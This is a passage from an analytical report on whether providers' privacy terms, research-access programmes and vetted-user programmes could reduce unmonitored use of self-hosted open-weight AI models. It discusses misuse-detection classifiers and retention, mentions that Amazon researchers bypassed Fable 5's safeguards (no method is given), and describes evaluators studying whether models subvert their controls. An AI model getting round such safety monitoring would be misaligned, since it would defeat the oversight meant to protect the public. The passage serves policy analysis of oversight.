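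It does show why some organisations distrust a promise to delete. A court can order a provider to keep data it intends to delete, whereas a provider that stored nothing has nothing to preserve. Customer-controlled storage falls between these two cases. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. A lawyer who worries about this may still prefer to run a model on the firm's own machines, though a court can also order the firm to hand over its records.

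### What monitoring remains

Under plain ZDR, Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. According to Forrester, when someone asks Fable 5 a risky question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can block it and pass it to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. In the table, "customer-held logs" refers to EFS and Private Safety Processing as their developers describe them.

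| What an outside party can do | 30-day retention | Customer-held logs | Plain ZDR | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a single harmful request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connect requests that look harmless alone | Yes | Yes, if the system works | No | No |
| Read flagged conversations | Yes, through approved reviewers | Generally only if the customer shares them | Only in exceptional cases | No |
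| Close the account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A self-hoster who moves to ZDR therefore gives the provider a chance to stop crude misuse, such as a direct request for malware. But existing customers who switch to ZDR are no longer covered by the longer-term checks. Suppose a provider detects 60% of serious misuse with ordinary retention and 20% with plain ZDR, and misuse is equally common among all its customers. If 100 existing customers switch to ZDR, the provider loses 40 percentage points of detection on each of them and gains 20 on each self-hoster who joins. It will detect more misuse overall only if more than 200 self-hosters join.

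Customer-held logs could greatly change this calculation. If EFS or Private Safety Processing detected 50% of serious misuse, the provider would lose only 10 percentage points of detection on each existing customer and gain 50 on each former self-hoster, so it would need 20 newcomers to break even. If the new systems worked no better than plain ZDR, it would again need 200. Of everything the companies have left out, the detection rates matter most here. The true break-even numbers are probably higher in both cases, because people who move to a monitored service for better privacy are less likely than average to be misusing the model.

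With the same made-up rates, Anthropic's June rule looks better than its critics suggest. Each ZDR customer who accepted retention would have raised detection by 40 points, and each who left to self-host would have lowered it by 20. The rule would therefore have done harm only if more than twice as many customers left as accepted. Customers who stayed on an older Claude model with ZDR, like Microsoft's employees, would not have changed detection.

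Better privacy terms will attract only some of the people who self-host for privacy. Digital Realty, for example, would have to lift its ban on sending customer data to outside models before it could use EFS for that data. Smaller users may not qualify, because both companies reserve these terms for approved businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system doesn't extend to people who use ChatGPT through a personal subscription. None of the 2026 changes help someone who runs a small model at home to keep a diary private.

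## When access was withdrawn

A sudden withdrawal of access is easier to study than an improvement in terms, because everyone who used the service has to choose something else on the same day. Customers respond to better terms over months, while prices and rival models keep changing. The best case so far is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off for all customers on 12 June 2026 and restored on 1 July. As far as the data show, developers who lost it mostly went back to an older Claude model. Use of a new open-weight model grew quickly in the same weeks, but that growth began with the model's release, four days after Fable 5 went offline.

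### The comparison a withdrawal allows

Researchers usually study such events with difference-in-differences. They measure the change among people who lost access, then subtract the change over the same weeks among similar people who didn't. Suppose the share of Fable 5 users running their own models rose from 5% in early June to 9% by the end of the month. If the share rose from 5% to 8% among developers who had only used older Claude models, something else probably caused three of the four percentage points, and the withdrawal caused one.

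The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the withdrawal. Data from several weeks before the withdrawal and from the weeks after access returns help to check this. For a regional block, researchers can use unaffected countries as the comparison. The outcome is hard to measure, because researchers would need to know how many people in each group run models themselves each week. Nobody seems to have published such figures for any of the episodes below.

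### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

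Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for all its customers. A log kept by the California programmer Simon Willison confirms that this included people in the United States. Willison's post of the same title (2026) records that his requests stopped working at 6:59 pm Pacific time, with an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8. Some later accounts wrongly say that only foreign users lost access. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, for example, writes that Fable "went dark outside the United States". The mistake matters for research because American users would have made a good comparison group if they had kept access.

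The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's platforms, and soon afterwards on other companies' clouds, but on worse terms. A new safety classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and these then went to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they would have to pay for it by use. Anthropic later moved that date to 12 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

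### What developers used instead

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. She used data from public pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to these crediting the model that helped. In the first three days, 82.3% of the Fable group's Claude-credited pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

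These percentages leave out anyone who stopped using Claude, because a pull request written with another company's model has no Claude line. Hua's other figures allow a rough check, though most of the group's pull requests don't show which tool the developers used, if any. Claude lines appeared on 6.7% of all the group's pull requests during the suspension, the same as before Fable 5 came out and well below the 16.5% in the first three days after its release. The developers therefore seem to have gone back to their earlier habits.

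Losing Fable 5 also had little effect on their work. Access to it raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The group opened about five pull requests per person per day before, during and after the suspension. Merging is a crude measure of productivity, because developers merged 95% of the sampled pull requests themselves. Still, a developer who works as fast with Opus 4.8 has no pressing reason to rent GPUs for an open-weight model.

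The episode was a mild test in other ways too. After four days, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. That is fast adoption, but few companies can have built much around a model that new. Fable 5's users had also accepted Anthropic's new 30-day retention rule, while some customers who objected to it had stayed away. The suspension therefore mainly affected people who didn't much mind being monitored. A hospital that lost every Claude model after a year of daily use might behave very differently.

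### The rise of GLM-5.2

The strongest apparent evidence of a move to open weights comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's data, argues that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The table groups its weekly figures. The four other Chinese developers are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, which all publish open-weight models.

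| Share of OpenRouter's prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Everyone else | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

GLM took far more share from other Chinese models than it could have taken from Claude. The combined share of Z.ai and the other four Chinese developers fell from 67.6% of tokens in the week of the suspension to 65.8% two weeks later. Developers outside the named groups gained almost five percentage points. Some of them may also publish open weights, so open-weight models as a whole could have gained share, but by a few points at most.

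The daily figures also don't fit the explanation that users switched to GLM models because they lost access to Fable 5. GLM models processed about 63 billion prompt tokens a day in early June, then 42, 36 and 50 billion on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the suspension. The figure jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Some people may have needed a few days to find a replacement, but GLM traffic was still below its early-June level on Monday, a working day without Fable 5.

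Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of 9 June to 5.63 trillion in the last full week of the month, when GLM processed about 2.1 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share as the market grew, it would have processed about one trillion more tokens in that last week, less than half of GLM's total. Even this comparison makes the blog's argument look stronger than it is, because the week of 9 June included Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch.

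Anthropic processed 32% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in June. It had processed the same share in May, according to a copy of Vercel's previous report published by Host Hunters. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% to 61%. Monthly totals could hide a dip in the second half of June, but they don't show customers leaving in large numbers.

Open-weight models were also widely used before the suspension. Tunguz calculates that they had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in early June, among models he could classify as open or closed. Two other open-weight coding models came out that week, Cohere's North Mini Code on 9 June and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code on 12 June. According to a New Stack article reposted on kapook.pages.dev, neither these models nor GLM-5.2 was built in response to the ban. North Mini Code runs on a single H100, so it would have suited a small company that wanted its own server.

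GLM-5.2 is much harder to self-host. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* puts it in the 744-billion-parameter class, and few developers have the hardware to run a model that large. Developers could use it without that hardware because Cloudflare (2026) offered it on its own servers from the day Z.ai published the weights. The GLM tokens in the table went through hosted services, as all OpenRouter traffic does.

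### What companies and governments said they would do

Two days after the suspension, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government. They asked for the models back and complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In the same article, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". She was predicting the effect this report examines and gave no example of it.

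In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and to disable or reroute it. The firm noted that Opus 4.8 was still available and recommended a compliance review before any switch. A company that followed this advice could continue its work without leaving Anthropic.

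Governments outside the United States had more reason to worry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. For countries without leading AI companies, the paper recommends protections including negotiated guarantees of access, computing capacity at home and open-weight models as a hedge. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Fortune that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" non-US models (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Japan, however, suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would replace one closed American provider with another.

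The threat was also narrower than some of these reactions imply. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other existing models as national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos's level (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A company content with an older model therefore had little to fear in June, though by the end of the year many ordinary products would be at least as capable as Mythos.

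None of these accounts names an organisation that moved to its own servers because of the suspension. Such a move could take months to approve and build, so it might not have been visible by the autumn. Because the directive was aimed at foreigners, employers outside the United States have more reason than American ones to fear a repeat, even though both lost access this time. If self-hosting has since grown faster at German or Japanese firms than at similar American ones, the directive is one plausible cause.

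### Cursor loses OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave much more notice when it decided to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, proposes ending access on 12 November, the longest notice OpenAI's contract provided for. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

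Cursor's customers had about eleven weeks to prepare and several easy alternatives. OpenAI's models made up only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Tunguz, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude on the day of the announcement. Developers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could buy them directly from OpenAI. There seem to be no public figures on which alternatives customers chose.

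Some Cursor users probably moved to Composer 2, Cursor's own model, which is based on a Moonshot model. Their requests would still pass through Cursor, so this would not add to unmonitored use. Cursor has more to gain from owning weights than its users do, because a company that resells another company's model can lose access to it when either company changes owner.

### Regional blocks

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is the best-studied regional block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared Italy with a weighted combination of other countries chosen to match its earlier trends. In the first working week of the ban, the share of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than expected. Use of Tor bridges, another way around blocks,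 also rose on the first working day. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier paper on the ban, found that people's output recovered fairly quickly and interpreted the searches as a sign that Italians were regaining access to ChatGPT.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) estimate that the ban initially cut Italian software developers' productivity by 8.7%. They caution that people who got around the ban reduce its measured effect. The search data cover all Italian internet users, so they don't show how many developers used a VPN.

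If many of these users did return through VPNs, they were using the same monitored service as before, and OpenAI could still read their requests but might have been wrong about their location. In 2023, though, blocked users had no open-weight alternative nearly as good as ChatGPT. A similar ban in 2026 would probably send more people to open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 is close enough to the best closed models for much everyday work.

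China is a less useful case, although the blocks there have lasted longer. OpenAI cut off API traffic from China in July 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered its customers free use of their own hosted models. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had officially served mainland China before, so the people affected were already using workarounds. Chinese developers were also publishing much better open-weight models in these years, so it would be very hard to separate the effect of the blocks from that of the models by comparing China with other countries.

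### Retired models

Providers withdraw access most often by retiring old models. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose access this way in January 2027. Retirement usually comes with months of notice and a better successor, so most customers move to the new model.

Scientists are an exception, because repeating an experiment requires the original model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) finds that research on language processing relies on a handful of models, and argues that their owners' decisions about retirement and price determine which results others can check. It proposes that researchers record the exact version they used and a plan for replicating the work after that version is gone. Downloading the weights solves this problem. To solve it without open weights, a closed provider would have to keep every old model running or hand over its weights.

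The paper also finds that researchers in richer countries are moving fastest to open-weight language models. They are moving from "classic pretrained models" such as Google's BERT, which people could already download, so the finding is not evidence that retirements drive scientists away from closed services.

### Why a restored offer may not bring people back

Switching costs alone may keep a firm on its own servers after the provider restores the service. The firm has also learned about the risk of depending on a provider, which gives it another reason not to switch back.

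Suppose a firm puts the chance of a sudden cut-off at 10% a year, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had seen one cut-off in ten years. If a cut-off happens the next year, the firm's estimate rises to two in eleven, or 18%. Nine more years without a cut-off would bring it back to 10%.

An enforceable guarantee might reduce it sooner, but Anthropic could not have given one that covered June's events. Customers lost Fable 5 because of a government order and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, generally had no remedy under their contracts. Only the US government could have promised foreign customers that they would not lose access this way again.

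Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, though a US ally, later built its own system, Galileo. Most new phones use GPS and Galileo together, so the precedent supports a less drastic outcome than Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. Companies may likewise use a closed model every day and keep an open-weight one only in reserve, which would add little unmonitored use.

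The former users were slow to return to Fable 5. Hua found that only 26.9% of their Claude-credited pull requests named it in the first half of July, compared with 82.3% before the suspension. Part of the drop is an artefact of one developer whose custom credit line named no model. Among pull requests that did name one, Fable 5's share was about 41%. Lost trust is only one possible reason for the rest of the drop. Anthropic had also limited subscribers' use of Fable 5, released Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned, and made the safety classifier stricter, and the novelty of a new model had worn off.

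People who already self-host for control would be even harder to attract. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where enthusiasts discuss running models at home, found that members valued privacy and control over their data, and that some resented the "paternalistic" filters on closed models. Many still considered closed models more capable and used them when they wanted to work efficiently. But when Fable 5 returned, its filter blocked more harmless coding requests than before, which gave these users another reason to keep a model of their own.

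## Research access and programmes for vetted users

Most businesses need only a model's answers, but many AI researchers have a reason to download weights because they want to explain those answers, which requires looking inside the model. Closed providers run several programmes for outside researchers, and others for vetted security and biology teams. The largest research programmes offer free use of the ordinary product, which can't replace weights for work on a model's internals. A few outside evaluators get much deeper access, but mainly to models and training records that they could never have downloaded.

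### What researchers need from a model

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) identifies researchers' needs from 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. The most basic need is repeated sampling, which means automatically sending a model thousands of prompts and collecting the answers. This is enough for much model evaluation, such as measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice.

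Other research needs deeper access to the model. Researchers use output probabilities, which a model calculates for every token it could produce next, to compute standard measures of performance and to see how close the model came to a different answer. Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment (making a model behave as its users want) involved fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works inside, needs the deepest access. Researchers read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes from a prompt, and change them to see how the answer changes.

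Researchers also want to know how the developer trained the model, and eight of the 12 complained that APIs don't provide this information. One author had explained a model's behaviour by assuming its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, the author learned that the developer had not, which made the explanation irrelevant.

In the table, embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company under an agreement with it.

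| What researchers need | Free API credits | Embedded evaluators | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Yes, until the credits run out | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
| A version that stays the same | Until the provider retires it | For the length of the agreement | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Only what the ordinary API shows | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the provider still sells it | Depends on the agreement | Yes, by any method |
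| Reading and changing activations | No | In some cases | Yes |
| Details of training | Only what is public | Some, in confidence | Only what is public |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, but usage rules limit the experiments | The company can ask for redactions | Yes |

### Free credits and subscriptions

OpenAI gives researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits up to $1,000 of API credits, which last a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, it reviews applications every three months and issues credits four to six weeks later, so someone who just misses a review can wait about four months. At the July price of GPT-5.6 Sol, $1,000 buys about 57,000 answers with 500-token prompts and 500-token answers, which is plenty for a simple evaluation. It buys only about 3,300 answers if each is 10,000 tokens long, as might happen on hard problems.

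OpenAI's credits work only with its publicly available models, so they save researchers money but give them no access that paying customers lack. Anthropic's free credits for safety and alignment research also exclude nonpublic and experimental models.

Larger programmes provide chat subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a plan to give scientists and mathematicians a year of access roughly equal to OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after 16 November instead provide seats on the cheaper Plus plan, currently three per award. Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists.

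These subscriptions can help a chemist with chemistry, but they do little for people who study AI, who, as Axios points out, mainly want weights and training data. A subscription might persuade a biologist to stop running a small open model for occasional questions, but a chat interface is poorly suited to processing 50,000 abstracts automatically.

Researchers also want the best models as research assistants. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that outside safety researchers should get models as good as those that AI companies' own employees use, because this would let them direct large amounts of AI labour at safety problems. Free credits don't provide equal access because they exclude unreleased models, and open weights don't provide it either.

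### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks that arise earlier, while a company trains a model or uses it internally. Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

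Anthropic began to offer something close to this in October. The company says it has given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

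Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing material, Anthropic's Pip White refused to supply it and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

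An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker formal protection because Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Deeper access probably leads to more redactions because evaluators see more that a competitor could use.

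OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access varies:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Its staff can read models' unedited reasoning but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
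- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

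Embedded evaluation will hardly affect self-hosting, however generous the terms become, because open-weight models were never an alternative for this work. METR can't learn how OpenAI's largest training run went by downloading GLM-5.2. The work also involves few people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six members each.

### Shared servers that open up a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) comes much closer to replacing a researcher's own copy of the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs and lets researchers inspect and alter their internal workings remotely.

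A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch, the programming toolkit that most AI researchers use. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations, each attached to a particular point in the model's computation, and sends the list to NDIF. NDIF's server runs the model, carries out each operation when the computation reaches that point, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

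In one example, a researcher gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of the many values in layer 16 (counting from zero) to 10. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". An ordinary API can't support this experiment because it accepts a prompt and returns an answer without exposing the model's internal values.

Sharing a model also saves money. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model with 530 billion parameters that needs a terabyte of GPU memory. Running it takes 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which cost about $26,000 a month at the October rental price of $2.74 an hour per GPU. If 20 research groups each need the model a twentieth of the time, sharing reduces the cost to about $1,300 a month per group. On an ordinary university computing cluster, each group would have to load and manage its own copy.

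Many researchers seem to need this help. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on a standard test of knowledge, on which random guessing would score 25%. Much better open-weight models were free to download by then, so the researchers probably lacked the hardware or the engineering skill to run them.

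NDIF therefore shows that a hosted service can replace a local copy if it provides internal access and costs less. A researcher who switches to it from a private machine reduces unmonitored use while still using an open-weight model. There seems to be no count of how many NDIF users gave up a local model and how many began experiments they couldn't have run before.

A closed provider would find such a service harder to offer. NDIF can return any internal value because anyone can already download the weights, but a closed provider would have to stop users from piecing together its secrets. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether this is possible. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model matter for an answer without seeing the exact numbers. Another warned that the results would still reveal much of the design, such as the number and size of the layers. A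 proposal from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, might help. Researchers would write their code using a mock version of the model, and the provider would then run that code on the real one.

### Which models researchers choose

The best evidence on substitution is Bucknall and Trager's count of the models in those 66 papers. The table leaves out 32 papers whose researchers studied only models they or their organisation had built.

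| Research area | API only | Open models only | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unusual inputs) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Half of the evaluation papers relied on an API alone, but none of the alignment or interpretability papers did. This is consistent with researchers using a closed service when it meets their needs and open models when it doesn't. If so, free credits would mostly support evaluation work, where an API was already the usual choice.

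The sample is small and ends in April 2023, when open models were much weaker. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited them, so they may have missed academics who work mainly with open models. A new count would be useful because researchers in 2026 can download models much closer to the best closed ones.

The interviews suggest that better access would mostly lead to research that nobody is doing now. Seven academics said that access often decides which projects they pursue, and one recalled that the lab "just settled on other projects". Another needed to fine-tune a large model but found even the open ones too expensive and complicated. If a closed provider had offered these researchers what they wanted, they would have done more research, and they had no local model to give up. The diversion ratio from self-hosting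 would therefore have been close to zero.

No published study seems to compare similar researchers with and without access. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) found that evidence on the risks and benefits of different access arrangements was generally lacking. Programmes tend to report their output. Anthropic, for example, says that more than 200 people have joined its safety research fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. These figures don't show which models the fellows would have used without the programme.

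To test whether internal access reduces unmonitored use of open-weight models, a provider could award places by lottery among qualified applicants, then check a year later which models the accepted and rejected applicants had used and where they had run them. OpenAI's plan to admit academics in stages through 2027 would allow a similar comparison, but it offers a chat subscription, the kind of access least likely to replace open weights.

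### Why some researchers will keep the weights

Even with full internal access through a service, researchers could not rerun their experiments once the provider retired the model. Bucknall and Trager recommend that providers keep old versions running after they release new ones, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also calls for stable, clearly labelled versions. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.1, but many papers spend longer than that in review. A researcher with a copy of the weights can still rerun an experiment to answer a reviewer's question.

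Independence from OpenAI is harder to provide. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Researchers with ordinary credits remain bound by OpenAI's usage policy, and in its FAQ OpenAI tells those whose safety work gets them suspended to appeal. A critic of OpenAI may reasonably prefer a model they can study without anyone's permission.

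Mozilla suggests letting an independent body run the access programme. Bucknall and Trager propose something similar, along with confidentiality agreements for people who receive the most sensitive access. An independent body could stop a company from choosing only friendly researchers, but confidentiality agreements would make the results harder to publish and check.

### The effect on unmonitored use

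Suppose 10,000 researchers run open-weight models on machines they control, and half of them switch to a closed service that gives them access to a model's internals. Unmonitored deployments would fall by 5,000, nearly a third of the number of exposed Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found on one day. But if one researcher in 1,000 has harmful plans, only five such people would switch even if they were as likely to do so as the others, and they would be less likely to because the service monitors its users.

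Many of these deployments also couldn't do much harm. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that most interpretability research used small toy models, some with a single layer. Someone studying such a model on a laptop counts as an unmonitored user, just as someone running GLM-5.2 without safeguards does, but poses far less risk.

Research access could reduce unmonitored use more through its effect on developers than through its effect on researchers. Bucknall and Trager quote an argument that some important safety research requires access to large trained models, a need that was one of the biggest motives for releasing them. If researchers could do that work through a service, developers would have one less reason to publish weights, which could reduce unmonitored use by everyone, not just researchers. The effect would probably be small because most leading open-weight models now come from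 companies with commercial reasons to publish.

### Vetted security and biology teams

Companies also restrict some models because they are too useful for hacking or for work with dangerous organisms. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The project expanded in June (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026), adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026).

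By November, Anthropic had a standing application process. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and price as the public Fable 5.2 but lacks Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply through separate verification programmes for security and life sciences, and enterprise customers can also use the model through a product called Claude Security. Organisations that want it for general software work cannot get access.

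These programmes address one reason people use open-weight models. A security tester may need a model to write a working attack on a client's system, and public closed models often refuse. About 260 of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs found using or recommending altered models were cybersecurity tools. A tester with access to Mythos gets a model that refuses such requests less often than Fable and is probably much more capable than any model they could run themselves.

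But many security professionals will still have reasons to use an open model:

- The programmes verify organisations, so freelancers, students and hobbyists may not qualify.
- Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies to Mythos. A tester whose contract forbids sharing a client's flaws may be unable to accept that.
- Some systems under test have no internet connection.
- Vetted users also lost Mythos 5 in the June suspension, so a careful defender would keep a spare model.

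A separate government cloud can remove some of these obstacles. At the end of November, Anthropic gave verified American public-sector security teams access to Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026)). Some of these teams could not have sent their data to an ordinary commercial service, so they are among the most likely to use Mythos instead of running a model on their own servers.

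Anthropic has apparently not published figures on what its vetted users ran before they got access or whether they stopped, so it is unclear whether access reduces their use of open-weight models. They could easily use Mythos to look for difficult flaws and keep a cheap open model for sorting routine alerts. Even if each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations had shut down one private server, total self-hosting would hardly have changed.

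The programmes can do little to reduce harmful use directly, because vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to misuse models. An attacker whom Anthropic rejects can still download GLM-5.2, which CAISI found can help develop exploits. Defenders with access to a stronger model may be able to fix flaws before that attacker finds them. This would make unmonitored use less dangerous, but not less common.
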